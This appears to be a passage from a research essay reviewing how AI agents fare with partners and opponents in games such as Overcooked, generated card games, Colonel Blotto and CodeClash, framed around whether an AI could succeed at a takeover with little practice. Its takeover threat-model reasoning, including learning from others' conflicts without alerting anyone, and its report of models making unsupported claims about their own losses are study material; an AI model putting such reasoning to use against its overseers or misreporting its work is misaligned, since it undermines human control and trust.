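Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn shared points by making and serving onion soup. Agents trained through self-play did excellently with copies of themselves and much worse with people. In one kitchen, the agents had learned to use only the top pot, so when a human partner filled the bottom one, they stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents had learned to rely on everyone walking round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

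Agents that train together settle on conventions, which can be arbitrary as long as both sides follow them. In the card game Hanabi, agents have learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, which a human partner would not guess.

Carroll and colleagues trained another agent alongside a crude imitation of human play built from about sixteen recorded games per kitchen. In a study with 60 people, this agent outscored the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

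Other-Play is a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. Suppose two agents have to meet at one of four doors, three blue and one green, without talking. Through self-play, one pair might settle on the second blue door and another on the third, so an agent from the first pair would miss an agent from the second. Other-Play shuffles the blue doors separately in each agent's view during training. "The second blue door" then means something different to each agent, so they learn to meet at the green one, which a stranger trained the same way would also choose. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies the method to a version of Overcooked in which only one cook can see the recipe. It randomly swaps the two ingredients in each cook's view.

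In Fictitious Co-Play, researchers first train a pool of partners through self-play, then train the final agent to work with the whole pool, so that it practises with many conventions. The pool may still leave out things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that has tomatoes as well as onions. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so every partner in the pool makes it. When a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it.

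Agents can also do badly with partners who do only part of the job. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with a partner that put ingredients in the pot but never started it cooking. The self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times a game but served no soup, because it never started the pot either. With a partner that served soup but never fetched an onion, it did almost nothing. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also did little when its partner had already taken over the plating, while agents trained with PopGen's more varied partners fetched about five onions a game.

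Results with people have improved as training partners have become more varied. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi was the only agent with which people in the ring-shaped kitchen scored more than with an expert human partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with six kinds of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. The paper reports the best results for one trained on varied kitchens as well as varied partners. Carroll and colleagues had guessed in 2019 that training across many kitchens might force agents to learn more general conventions. Scores with people still tend to be lower than scores between AIs, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) attributes to the participants' level of experience with the game.

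Other researchers have built agents that work out during play what sort of partner they have and adjust. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) can do this with new partners, but the claim covers only partners "in a similar strategy space" to those it trained with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that infers its partner's intentions and switches between several ways of playing. Its method could fail to distinguish between strategies if the designers described the possible intentions too loosely.

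### Partners and opponents

Agents trained through self-play beat experts at Go and StarCraft but did badly at making soup with human partners. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games in which the AI moves first and the human second. In the competitive game, the AI goes right, where it expects a good opponent to leave it 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI goes left because it expects the human to continue to the best outcome, worth 8 to both, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

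In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever mistakes the opponent makes. But in a cooperative task, a partner's mistakes can ruin a joint plan, so an agent that beats champions can still be a very poor partner.

A good partner can also be a weak opponent. If an agent in the ring-shaped kitchen always stepped aside when somebody came towards it, people would find it easy to work with, but people competing with it for a narrow path would walk at it to make it move. An agent that works out what sort of partner it has could be deceived, since an opponent could behave like one type until the agent had adjusted, then switch.

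People's ability to learn an agent's habits can help the agent when they cooperate with it and hurt it when they compete against it. Carroll and colleagues think that their self-play agents did better with real people than with an imitation of a person that couldn't adapt because real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. In the smallest kitchen, the agents kept trying to carry soup by one route, even when a person standing in a corner blocked it. People learned to keep out of the corner, but an opponent who learned the same habit could have stayed there to stop the soup.

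An agent usually fails with a partner because their conventions don't match, whereas an opponent looks for whatever the agent is worst at. Success with partners therefore doesn't imply success against opponents, or vice versa.

### One weak step

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference it can make if somebody looks for an agent's weakness. A job takes five steps, and the agent must get all five right. Each step is one of ten kinds. The agent succeeds 90% of the time at nine of these kinds and 30% of the time at the tenth, and its success at one step doesn't affect the others.

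Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at nine kinds of step and 30% of the time at a tenth, and a job takes five steps. If each kind is equally likely at every step, the agent's chance of success at each step is (9 × 90% + 30%) / 10, or 84%. Its chance of finishing the job is 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or about 42%. An opponent who can force the tenth kind every time reduces that to 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%.

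| Who chooses the five steps | Finishes the job, if nine kinds are at 90% | Finishes the job, if nine kinds are at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 42% | 66% |
| An opponent who doesn't know the weak kind and never repeats a kind | 39% | 62% |
| An opponent who knows the weak kind but can force only one step, with the rest left to chance | 15% | 22% |
| An opponent who knows the weak kind and can force every step | 0.2% | 0.2% |

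An opponent who doesn't know the weakness does hardly better than chance. However she chooses a step, it has a one in ten chance of being the weak kind, and her best strategy is to avoid forcing the same kind twice. If she forces one kind all five times, she usually picks a strong one, and the agent finishes the job 53% of the time.

The second column of figures shows what she would face after the developers improved every kind of step except the weak one. The agent's average success at a step rises from 84% to about 92%, which would look like good progress on a benchmark, but the agent does no better against the opponent in the last row.

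Few real opponents control every step, and an agent that knew its own weakness might find a way around it. The opponent's knowledge matters most in the example, and she may quickly learn which kind of step the agent is weak at. If she sees the original agent fail at a single randomly drawn step, her chance of naming the weak kind rises from 10% to 44%. If she can run a copy of the agent, she can test it before any real attempt. Ten trials of each kind of step, a hundred in all, would identify the weak one about 99 times in 100.

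## Unfamiliar games and first meetings with an opponent

An opponent can't target an agent's weak step until she has learned something about the agent, and she hasn't had the chance to do that when they first meet. If the game is also new to both of them, each has to work out good play from the rules, so lack of practice should hurt the agent no more than it hurts her. Language models have played tens of thousands of such contests against one another. Contests between machines and people are much rarer, and they differ widely in what each side knew beforehand.

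### Card games from a generator

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of premise 3. They wrote a program that invents two-player, zero-sum card games with betting, in which each player holds cards that the other can't see. The simplest games resemble Kuhn poker, a textbook three-card version of poker. The generator then adds auctions, rounds in which both players move at once, chances to look at the opponent's cards, and rules that apply only under certain conditions.

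A number, the seed, determines each game. The program assembles the rules from ready-made parts and joins the descriptions of those parts into an English rulebook. It then plays the game 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. The researchers picked 50 of those games, each as different as possible from the ones already picked.

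Game 4643 is one of the harder games. The deck has eight cards: a ten, jack, queen and king in clubs and in hearts. Alice and Bob start with ten chips each, pay three into the pot and get three cards. If Alice's cards are all clubs or all hearts, she secretly sees one of Bob's cards. In the first betting round, they can bet as much as they like. Each can then look at one of the other's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. Both draw another card, and whoever has more chips gets a free look. A second betting round follows, with bets of one chip. Then there is another round of secret choices if either player holds a pair, and a chance to swap cards if Alice holds a king. The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three.

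No model can have memorised how to play these games. Models can still apply knowledge of bluffing, probability and reading rules, and Shadarevian and colleagues wanted to measure this ability. The games are therefore composite tasks of the kind in premise 2, with an opponent added.

Twelve language models played 40,412 matches. Nine played in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. A match was a single deal. Two models played each deal twice, swapping seats in between, so good cards helped both equally. Each model received the rulebook, a record of what it had seen so far and a list of legal moves. It had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know which model it was playing.

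Every match was thus zero-shot and, in effect, a first encounter. The other model retained nothing between deals, so it played a fixed policy.

Astra finished first, 0.72 chips a game above the average model, although the next three models were too close to rank below it with confidence. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, finished last, 2.56 below the average. Scores are the difference between the two players' chips, so a model that takes three chips from its opponent scores six. The ranking only compares the twelve models with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them played well.

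### Against perfect play

Shadarevian and colleagues computed an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies, taking both seats in each deal. Over both seats, no player can average more than zero against an equilibrium strategy.

The five strongest models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip either way. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal, a large loss when the stake in a game like 4643 is three chips.

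The researchers also scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament by their regret, meaning the chips a single move gives up compared with the best move, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. (In learning theory, regret covers a whole series of rounds.) Astra's moves had zero regret 99.1% of the time, and at least 98.6% at each level of difficulty. For strong models as a group, the share of moves with zero regret fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest. For the weakest models, it fell from 89% to 69%.

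Most of the harder games were too large to solve on one machine. In the hardest third, the researchers could score decisions in only two games. In the rest, the models can be ranked only by their matches against each other. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.6 chips in the eight hardest games, compared with 3.3 over all fifty, so the ranking becomes clearer as the games get harder. But nobody knows how far the leading models were from perfect play in those games.

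In small games, lack of practice barely hurt the best models. After reading an unfamiliar rulebook, they played about as well as an opponent using a computed equilibrium. This is strong evidence for the mildest form of premise 3, where the opponent responds but can't learn.

### Predictable players

A model can break even against an equilibrium player and still lose to an opponent who notices its habits, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock can. Equilibrium players avoid this by choosing at random between moves that earn the same.

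A simplified betting game shows what this is worth. Alice is equally likely to hold a jack or a king, and Bob holds the queen. The pot has two chips. Alice can bet two more or stop, and if she stops, the higher card wins. If she bets, Bob must match the bet or give up the pot. She always bets with a king and can win with a jack only by bluffing. At equilibrium, she bluffs with half her jacks, and Bob matches half her bets.

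| What Alice does with a jack | Average chips she collects from an equilibrium Bob | Average chips she collects from a Bob who knows her habit |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 1.5 | 1 |
| Bluffs half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always bluffs | 1.5 | 1 |

If Bob plays an equilibrium strategy, how often Alice bluffs doesn't affect her income. But if he knows that she never bluffs, he gives up whenever she bets, and if he knows that she always bluffs, he matches every bet. Either response cuts her income by a third.

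The models in GENSTRAT had habits of this kind. Shadarevian and colleagues identified the situations in which every optimal strategy randomises, and gave each model the same prompt ten times. The strongest models nearly always gave the same answer, and Astra varied its answer in only 9% of the situations. This is harmless in a single deal against a stranger, but an opponent who played the same model repeatedly could learn how it plays when it holds a jack.

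In these games, an opponent would gain little from knowing how a model behaves in these situations. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a best-responding opponent could win by exploiting that behaviour, with all the model's other moves held at equilibrium. The gain was about 0.02 chips a deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top group and 0.13 against the weakest.

The figure is low because randomising matters little in the games that the researchers solved. It matters much more in games such as rock-paper-scissors. The calculation also leaves out ordinary mistakes, which a real opponent could exploit. So it shows that the best models are hard to exploit in small betting games, but the result doesn't extend to games in which being predictable does more harm.

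Game 4968 shows another way a player can lose chips by not knowing its opponent. The game has only three cards, and the rules reveal who holds the queen. Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13. But Llama matched every bet when it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against it. Although Astra ranked first overall, its estimated strength in this game was 0.95 chips below the average. GPT-5.4 folded when it held the queen, which happened to be right because hardly any of its opponents bluffed.

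Astra's bluff was sound against a careful player but bad against Llama, and Astra had no way to tell from a single deal which it faced. A person who had seen Llama play twice would have stopped bluffing.

### Knowing the opponent's strategy

Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. Three models wrote computer programs with complete strategies for both seats in 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs. In some matches, the player received the rulebook, the opponent's program and a plain description of that program. In others, with the same deals, it received only the rulebook.

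Seeing the program gained the models 0.72 chips a game on average, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 1.30. For five of the games, the researchers could also work out the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored the models from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, though luck with the cards can push a score slightly above 1.

| Model | Told the opponent's program | Not told |
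|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the stronger models were given a description of the opponent's program, they exploited it almost perfectly, with no practice at the game or against that opponent. The description in effect prepared them. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell well short of the maximum of 1. No player could have reached 1 reliably without the description, because the best response depends on what the opponent will do. The shortfall therefore reflects the information the models lacked and is little evidence of how skilled they are.

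Llama scored the same on these five games whether or not it saw the program, so seeing the program helps only a player that can use it. All these numbers are rough because they come from just five games.

Other results from the tournament also suggest that the best models win more by calculating well than by understanding their opponents. Their lead over the weakest models was about 1.9 chips a game larger in games where later events matter a lot to the best move than in games where they matter little. The lead was smaller in games where the best move depends heavily on who the opponent is. Another language model graded nearly 10,000 samples of the players' written reasoning. Planning ahead was associated with higher winnings in the games that call for it, as was careful reasoning about the player's own cards, but reasoning about the opponent was not.

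This matters for premise 3 because fixed tasks also reward calculation. A model can do well in a contest by treating the opponent as part of the puzzle. But a model that plays each deal with no memory of earlier ones has almost no basis for judging how its opponent plays, so the test couldn't have revealed much ability to do that. Shadarevian and colleagues didn't test whether a model could learn how its opponent plays over repeated play.

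### Other new games

The strongest models' lead grew as the games became less like ordinary poker, but similarity to poker made no difference once the researchers allowed for other differences between the games. Both results count against the explanation that the models were just good at poker, which fills a great deal of their training text. If that were so, the strongest models should have led by most in the games closest to ordinary poker.

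They also built six games with no connection to the betting generator. Three are card games, one of them about secret objectives and accusations. The fourth is a board game played on a grid of hexagons, in which players can't see the whole board. The fifth is a market in which two firms compete over several periods, and the last is a contract negotiation with private values and free conversation. Ten models played all six games.

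Each game ranked the models much as the first fifty had. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and was 0.95 for the six together. The models' general ability explains only part of this agreement. The correlation was still 0.90 after the researchers controlled for scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With only ten models, however, the true value could be as low as 0.34.

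In the negotiation, stronger models kept more of each deal for themselves. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted terms worse than walking away. These rankings show that skill in one kind of contest carries over to others. Nobody computed perfect play for the six games, so the rankings don't measure how well the models played.

Matches in the main tournament were also very short, with 193,836 moves recorded across 40,412 matches, or about 2.4 moves per player per match. A player who makes so few decisions has little time to form a plan that later fails. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* tests models on a long cooperative card game in which players tire as their deck runs down. An expert can play about 15 rounds before the deck runs out, and someone who moves at random lasts about 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lasted about 7.7. The game has no rival player, and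 newer models may do better, but the results show that doing well in short games need not mean doing well in long ones.

### Newcomers against trained opponents

In GENSTRAT both sides were beginners, but Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, let the opponent practise first. They asked o1, an OpenAI model, to invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code for them. In one game, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of thirteen. Nobody may claim a square next to one already taken, and a player who cannot move loses.

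The benchmark gg-bench has 126 games. For each game, the researchers trained a program through self-play for a million steps and saved four versions along the way. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and they used the losing version as the language models' opponent. This ensured that the opponent could be beaten. The better versions won 91% of their games against the chosen opponents.

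Each language model played every game 30 times. At each turn it received the rules, the current position and the legal moves. GPT-4o won 9% of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 10%. Among models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek-R1 won 33% and o1 won 36%.

Few of GPT-4o's failures came from illegal moves; most were ordinary losses. In a game called Cross Over, where each side tries to get its pieces past the other's, o1 exchanged pieces with its opponent, left its own back line undefended, and never moved one of its pieces.

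In early 2025, the best unpractised models lost about two-thirds of their games against fairly weak programs that had practised. Models have improved a lot since, and we can't infer from these scores how Astra would do. The design is still useful because it is closer to many real contests, in which one side knows the field and the other is new to it.

Practice can help much more than this in games that specialists have studied deeply. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which language models designed general methods for playing games, which the developers tested on more than 400 games. One method, which combined search with a learned policy, also played against the best specialised programs. It scored at most 0.2% against Stockfish at chess, 0% against YaneuraOu at shogi, and between 0.1% and 0.2% against KataGo on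 a small Go board. Searching sixteen times as much hardly helped. At Hearts, it scored about 40% against a program called Xinxin.

Hearts involves more luck than chess, and fewer people have worked on Hearts programs than on chess engines. A newcomer's disadvantage therefore depends on how much there is to know about the game and how much of it the opponent has learned. Few human specialists are as far ahead of a clever beginner as the chess engine Stockfish is.

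### Practising from the rulebook

A program that has the exact rules of a game can create its own practice. According to *The International General Game Playing Competition*, a history of the contest, the competition began in 2005 to encourage programs that can play many different games from a description of the rules alone. The organisers also held matches between programs and people, called "Carbon versus Silicon".

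IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* reports that the first programs tried to keep as many moves open for themselves as possible and leave the opponent few. They struggled against people in the first match in 2005. From 2007, according to the same article, programs played random games to the end from each possible move and compared how often those games led to victory, and people never won one of the matches again. In 2012, the program CADIA-Player convincingly beat Chris Welty of IBM over three games, according to IIIM's *CADIA-Player Named 2012 GGP Champion*.

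The programs had received only the rules, so they couldn't have trained for these games. A human player might recognise a game as similar to one he knew. He could also adapt, but three games gave him little time to learn how the program played.

These programs were zero-shot by the definition used here because they had no earlier attempts at the game, but they practised thousands of times during the match itself. Such practice is an answer to the no-practice objection wherever somebody can supply exact rules.

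Language models can now write the simulations that game-playing agents practise in. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a model turns the description of a game into a program that simulates it, and one agent trained by trial and error inside that simulation. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played without such training, in every game they played, including backgammon and a bargaining game. In games with no hidden information, where the simulation was nearly perfect, an agent that searched through it usually did better than the trained agent.

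An inaccurate simulation limits how well the method works. For games with hidden cards, the developers also supplied 100 records of earlier play. The simulation of gin rummy was so poor that they didn't train an agent on it. Writing a program that predicts how a group of people will respond to a threat would be far harder than writing one for gin rummy.

### People who didn't know, and people who did

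Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players negotiate in private, promise each other support and often break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league in 2022, under an ordinary player's name. In 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

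Cicero had already trained on a large collection of human games and through self-play, and its opponents were regular players of the game. The first encounters were unusual because the opponents did not know they were facing a program. Cicero played 40 games against six people each, and the average opponent met it about three times. People could respond to what it did within a game, but they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. If they had known what it was, they could have refused to deal with it or agreed to attack it first.

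Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Language models train on text full of arguments and the debate champions were experts, so neither side was new to persuasion. But the study compared persuaders with each other, and its result doesn't show how persuasive the systems would be to people who had learned their methods. Listeners who are determined to resist are harder to persuade than those with an open mind.

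Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, organised a tournament whose players did know that they would face language models. The tournament used a version of Colonel Blotto, a classic game about dividing forces between battlefields. Each player is a presidential candidate who divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

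An even split gives each state about 11 trips. A player can beat it by abandoning one state and adding a little to the others. A player who expects this can abandon two, and so on, up to a point, so the best plan depends on how far the other players have taken this reasoning. The winning entry in one of the tournaments gave the states 2, 22, 3, 14, 22, 17, 15, 4 and 1 trips. It beats an even split by five states to four, and its small allocations win states that other players have left empty.

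In each of three tournaments, every entry played every other entry once. The first had 205 people. The second had 207 people and one entry from each of several language models. The third had 207 human entries and 207 from language models. People took the top ten places in all three.

The top ten makes people look stronger than the averages do. In the third tournament, each entry faced 413 opponents and earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The published scores imply that people averaged about 238 points and language models about 175, but small open models lowered the language models' average. The best models of 2025 scored well above the average person. Entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, those from Grok 4 averaged 291 and those from GPT-5 averaged 277. The human winner scored 357.

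The models were also easier to predict. In the third tournament, 27% of their entries were close to an even split, compared with 7% of human entries, and 43% of the numbers they chose ended in 1. An opponent who expected so many 11s could have answered with 12s.

Colonel Blotto dates from 1921, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. The organisers recruited volunteers on YouTube and social media, and avoided directly inviting students who had studied the game in class. The game was probably new to many of the volunteers, though some may have known it.

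People could enter a different plan in each tournament, but they changed their plans very little. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their choices more on the rules of the game than on their opponents. But all three tournaments had the same deadline, so people could guess what language models would do but couldn't learn from the results of one tournament before entering the next.

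## Adapting to opponents over repeated contests

In most real conflicts, unlike in the Colonel Blotto tournaments, both sides see the result of each attempt and then try again. An AI that starts badly may improve with practice, but so may its opponents. We therefore need to know how much practice helps an AI, and whether the AI adjusts when its opponents do.

Unlike AlphaStar's network, which changed as it trained, a language model's network normally stays the same while people use it. The model can therefore carry lessons from one contest to the next only as text, such as a record of past games, notes in a file, or changes to a program it is writing.

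### Twelve student competitions

Tsinghua University in China holds a yearly competition in which the organisers invent a game, publish its rules and invite contestants to write programs that play it. Yang, Liu and colleagues turned twelve of these games into a benchmark, AAArena, in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), with 1,920 archived programs written by humans as opponents. A language-model agent takes the contestant's place and writes a program, which then plays without further help.

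The agent receives the rules, the rankings and the code of the human program ranked 40th, but it can't read the other programs. It can practise by testing its program against 128 opponents of its choice and studying detailed replays of those matches. It can also practise by submitting the program up to 16 times for a full evaluation against every human program, which returns a rating, a rank and the result against each opponent. Its final score is its best full evaluation, and it ranks first if no human program has a higher rating.

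Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the seven models. It came first in six of the twelve games, and no model came first in the other six. The ranks below are medians of three runs. The researchers measured the length of the rules by rewriting them in a formal language and counting the parts, which gives chess a length of 1,551.

| Game | Length of rules | Human programs | Rank of Opus 5.5 | Rank of GLM-5.3 |
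|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 | 4 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 | 1 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 | 2 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 | 1 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 | 17 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 | 2 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 | 26 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 | 22 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 | 9 |

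Opus 5.5 didn't always come first, but in each game at most 7% of the human programs had a higher rating.

Yang, Liu and colleagues associate the weaker results with longer rules. But the six games with the longest rules also have the most human programs, at least 170 each, while the other six have at most 141. Coming first is harder in a larger field, so we can't determine from these results how much the length of the rules matters.

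None of this is zero-shot, because the agent practises on the game before its best result. The archived programs also stay fixed, whereas a student could have revised a program that lost to a newcomer. The agent's final score comes from the opponents it practised against, so it doesn't measure how the agent's program would do against new ones.

### From the first submission to the best

The gap between an agent's first submission and its best one roughly measures how much practice helps. The most detailed example is GLM-5.3 playing Dorado. GLM-5.3 is a model from Z.ai, the Chinese company that sponsored the study. In Dorado, two players recruit heroes, send them to mine gold, and spend the gold on more heroes or on upgrades. A player wins by destroying the other's base, or by having more gold and stronger heroes when time runs out.

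GLM-5.3 started at rank 41, about the same as the human program it had received, and finished at rank 2.

| Full evaluation | What the agent had changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kept mining, and attacked only a weakened enemy base | 36 |
| 8 | Stopped counting dead miners, and spread the living ones out | 29 |
| 9 | Spread the miners out more strictly | 18 |
| 10 | Kept track of when each mine was open | 14 |
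| 11 | Spent its upgrades on two main heroes | 3 |
| 16 | Let one hero counterattack, but only after sustained aggression | 2 |

The program's rating rose by 428 points between the second evaluation and the last. Under the rating formula, a player rated that far above an opponent should score about 92% against them.

The biggest gains came from understanding the game better. For example, several heroes at one mine produce no more gold than the best of them would alone, and the early programs did too little to spread heroes out. The agent had the rules from the beginning but needed practice to turn them into good play. Of the changes in the table, only the counterattack depends much on how an opponent behaves.

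Some experiments failed. A team of four heroes dropped the program to rank 46, and using the Sacrifice ability unconditionally dropped it to rank 43. Each time, the agent went back to its best version and tried something else. It could do this because a bad submission used up only one of its 16 evaluations. According to the no-practice objection, a failed takeover attempt would have much worse consequences.

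The agent also had more practice than the figure of 128 suggests. It played each chosen opponent from both sides, for 256 games with replays. The full evaluations added at least 5,168 results, since each covered all 323 human programs. This is far less experience than AlphaStar had, but thousands more attempts than an AI would get at takeover.

Dorado supports the sceptics on one point, because an agent given the rules and a decent starting program still had a lot to learn by playing. It is also evidence against the idea that AI always needs millions of trials to learn something new.

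### More practice and better practice

More practice did not keep helping at the same rate. Yang, Liu and colleagues tripled both of GLM-5.3's allowances in four games that it hadn't won. Its best rank stayed at 17 in Generals and 22 in LOTA, but improved from 26 to 19 in Miracle and from 9 to 6 in AntWar2.

The kind of practice made a clearer difference. When the researchers replaced the replays with a report of only whether the program had won, GLM-5.3 finished 11th instead of 1st in Pacman, 22nd instead of 9th in AntWar, and 23rd instead of 15th in Miracle. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) describes an earlier contest between programs written by graduate students and by language models. In one version, the models revised their programs. According to Yang, Liu and colleagues, those models saw scores but no replays, which the AAArena results suggest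 is a serious handicap.

Practising only against the four best human-written programs gave the lowest ratings in all three games. The researchers suggest that an agent learns less from repeated mismatches than from opponents nearer its own level. Outside a benchmark, an agent may not be able to choose such opponents.

GLM-5.3 could also learn by watching matches between other programs. This matters for the no-practice objection because an AI could study other people's conflicts without taking part or alerting anyone. In this test, GLM-5.3 rose from 10th to 1st in Pacman, from 41st to 19th in AntWar and from 27th to 15th in Miracle. But it still had up to 16 full evaluations of its own program, so it wasn't learning from observation alone.

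Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that watching others may help an agent improve after it stops learning from its own matches. They compare GLM-5.3's 15th place in Miracle after watching others with its 26th place in the main test. However, GLM-5.3 also came 15th in Miracle, with the same allowances, when it practised on its own matches in the test comparing replays with bare results. The difference could easily be ordinary variation between runs.

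The researchers also classified the code in the best programs. Fixed rules and scoring formulas made up 79% of the code that chose moves, and pathfinding made up another 13%. At most 8% guessed hidden information, modelled the opponent or chose at random. Such a program could be predictable, but the AAArena opponents could not learn its patterns.

### When both sides revise their programs

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is another contest between programs, but one in which the opponents do learn. It set eight language models against one another in six games, including poker, a tank battle and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other in shared computer memory.

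A tournament has fifteen rounds. Before each round, both models have up to thirty steps to edit their programs. The programs then play each other, and both models receive the records but can't see each other's code. A model carries over nothing from earlier rounds except what it has saved in files, so keeping useful notes is part of the task.

Each of the 28 possible pairs played ten tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, closely followed by GPT-5 and o3. Sonnet 4.5 won more often as tournaments went on, while GPT-5 started well but did worse later. A one-round test would not have shown this difference.

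The models' programs also varied a lot from one tournament to another. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared the code a model wrote in ten separate tournaments against the same opponent in BattleSnake, a game where snakes compete to survive on a grid. On a scale where 1 means identical text, GPT-5's programs had an average similarity of 0.41 in the first round and 0.16 in the last. An opponent who studied the program from one tournament might therefore learn less than expected about the next one, although programs with different code can still play alike.

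### Why losers kept losing

Models that lost a round usually lost the next one too. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those straight after a single loss. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a single loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won less than 15% of the time and every other model less than 10%. Yang, Lieret and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to rethink a strategy that isn't working.

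But these figures combine results against all opponents, and a loss is more likely when the opponent is strong. Suppose a model meets two opponents equally often and always has a 95% chance of beating one and a 47% chance of beating the other. It wins 71% of its rounds overall. About 91% of its losses are to the stronger opponent, so it wins only 51% of the rounds that follow a loss, even though its play hasn't changed.

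We can use the published ratings of each model's strength in each game to estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 should beat each opponent. If those chances stayed constant throughout a tournament, Sonnet 4.5 would win about 55% of rounds after a loss. Differences between opponents and between games therefore seem to explain only part of the drop from 71% to below a third. The estimate is rough because the researchers fitted the ratings to whole tournaments, not single rounds.

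The rest of the drop could occur even if the losing model learned something. Each model writes a new program for every tournament, and one side may happen to start with a much better design. If both sides then improve at the same speed, the side that is behind keeps losing. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18.2% of the time, so models seldom overtook each other. This figure doesn't measure how much either side improved.

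Records of how the models worked give more direct evidence that they learned poorly. Yang, Lieret and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each edit had any basis in the match records or in the model's own tests. For every model except the two versions of Claude Sonnet, more than 65% of rounds contained edits with no such basis. Models often read only the opening lines of a match record and then stated why they had lost. Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about the cause of a defeat in 17% of rounds overall and 46% of rounds in BattleSnake.

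Most models also used new code without checking that it worked better. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. Three of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand, and GPT-5's judgments matched their majority view 88% to 94% of the time.

These models date from 2025, and a model that tests its changes and reads replays properly could do much better. GLM-5.3 used replays well in AAArena, but it never faced an opponent that was also learning.

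Low recovery rates could also help an AI that starts ahead. Both sides in CodeClash were language models, so whenever one failed to recover, another kept its lead. An AI with a good first attempt might also stay ahead of people if they were equally slow to recover, but CodeClash doesn't test how fast people recover.

### Seeing the opponent's code

In a smaller experiment, Yang, Lieret and colleagues let three models read each other's Core War programs. Before each editing phase, a model received a copy of its opponent's program from the previous round.

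| Model | Rounds won | Change from the usual setting | Rounds in which it read the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

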